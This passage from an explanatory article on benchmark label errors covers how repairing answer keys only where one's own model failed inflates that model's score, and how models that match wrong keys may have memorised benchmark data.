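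Precision changes with the defect rate, so the Rogan-Gladen formula is safer when the auditor moves to another benchmark. It uses the share of sound items that the auditor accepts instead of P. Both methods need R, which nobody can measure from flagged items alone.

### Reviewing only the items that a model fails

Developers often look for wrong reference answers among their own model's failures, because failures seem to need explaining. Correcting only the reference answers found this way is one-sided, since it restores marks the model deserved but never removes marks it gained by matching a wrong reference answer.

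Before any correction, the measured score differs from the true score by e(m − b), where e is the share of items with wrong keys, b is the model's true accuracy on those items, and m is how often its answer matches the wrong key. If reviewers check only the answers marked wrong and make no mistakes, the model gains credit for its correct answers but keeps credit for answers that matched a wrong key, so its score is too high by em.

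Suppose 40 of a benchmark's 400 reference answers are wrong, and models A and B each answer 288 of the other 360 items correctly. On the 40 defective items, A answers 24 correctly and matches the wrong reference answer on 10. B answers 30 correctly and matches the wrong reference answer on 2. Those 2 are among the 10 that A matched, and B answers the other 8 correctly. A's developer reviews every item marked wrong for A and corrects the 30 wrong reference answers among them.

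| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original keys | 74.5% | 72.5% |
| Keys repaired where A failed | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| All keys repaired | 78.0% | 79.5% |

Every repair was correct, yet A's score is now too high and A still appears to lead B. The ten unrepaired keys are the ones on which A got credit for a wrong answer. In practice, both scores would go up and the developer could describe each change truthfully, so a reader would have little reason to suspect the result.

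Such a review can miss most of the bad labels. On RVL-CDIP, Larson and Leach also tested flagging every page where a classifier's answer differed from the label, which amounts to reviewing all its failures. Depending on the classifier, those pages contained only 23.5% to 38.4% of the bad labels. The rest were on pages where the classifier's answer matched the label and was scored as correct. A review of language models' failures would probably miss a smaller share, since these models have less chance to learn a benchmark's labelling habits.

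Reviewing the items that any of several models failed reduces the problem, because a wrong key then goes unnoticed only if every model's answer matches it. The review should use models from different developers and include a random sample of the items that all of them passed. In the example above, only 10 of A's 298 credited answers were wrong, so a random sample of 50 would contain fewer than two of them on average. A sample that small can rule out a serious problem but not a modest one.

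### When a model agrees with wrong keys

A model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answers as the answer key may have been trained on it. Land and Bikel's study included reward models, which score other models' replies and which developers use in training. On items that the method had flagged in the four preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models.

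Low agreement is normal here because the method selects items on which strong models reject the label. A model that chose at random between two replies would agree with the label only half the time, so weakness alone can't explain 78% agreement. If memorisation were the whole explanation, and the model otherwise agreed at its peers' rate of 38%, it would have memorised about 65% of these labels (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.38 ≈ 0.78).

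Land and Bikel suggest two possible causes. The model's developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, some of which may overlap with the benchmarks. They may also have selected data or model versions that did well on these benchmarks, which would favour the benchmarks' labelling patterns even if the model never saw a test item. A third possibility is that the model and the labels happen to favour the same kind of reply, such as short ones. Skywork has not released the training data for this version, so outsiders can't check for overlap.

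A model's agreement with a wrong key is much stronger evidence of memorisation when the wrong answer is arbitrary. Few models would independently reach the MedCalc-Bench key of −2.75, which came from recording haemoglobin as albumin. A model that gave several such numbers without showing a calculation would almost certainly have seen them. Agreement proves very little if the key repeats a popular misconception or an error from a web page that the model can search, or if the only possible answers are yes and no.

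A fair test therefore compares the model with others of similar ability, on wrong keys that it would be unlikely to match unless it had seen them. Changing the questions would provide a further check. In the museum example, if the notice stopped entry 30 minutes before closing instead of 45, the correct answer would become 17:00. A model that still gave the old key's wrong answer of 16:30 would probably be recalling it, because a model that had only misread the original notice would not be especially likely to repeat that time.

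The word-sense study found little such agreement in Claude Fable 5, but a model with low agreement may still have seen the questions. Developers can remove answers from training data and leave the questions in, or train on a corrected key. Memorisation also makes defects harder to find. If most strong models have memorised a public answer key, they will repeat its mistakes, and the items with wrong keys will look like easy ones.
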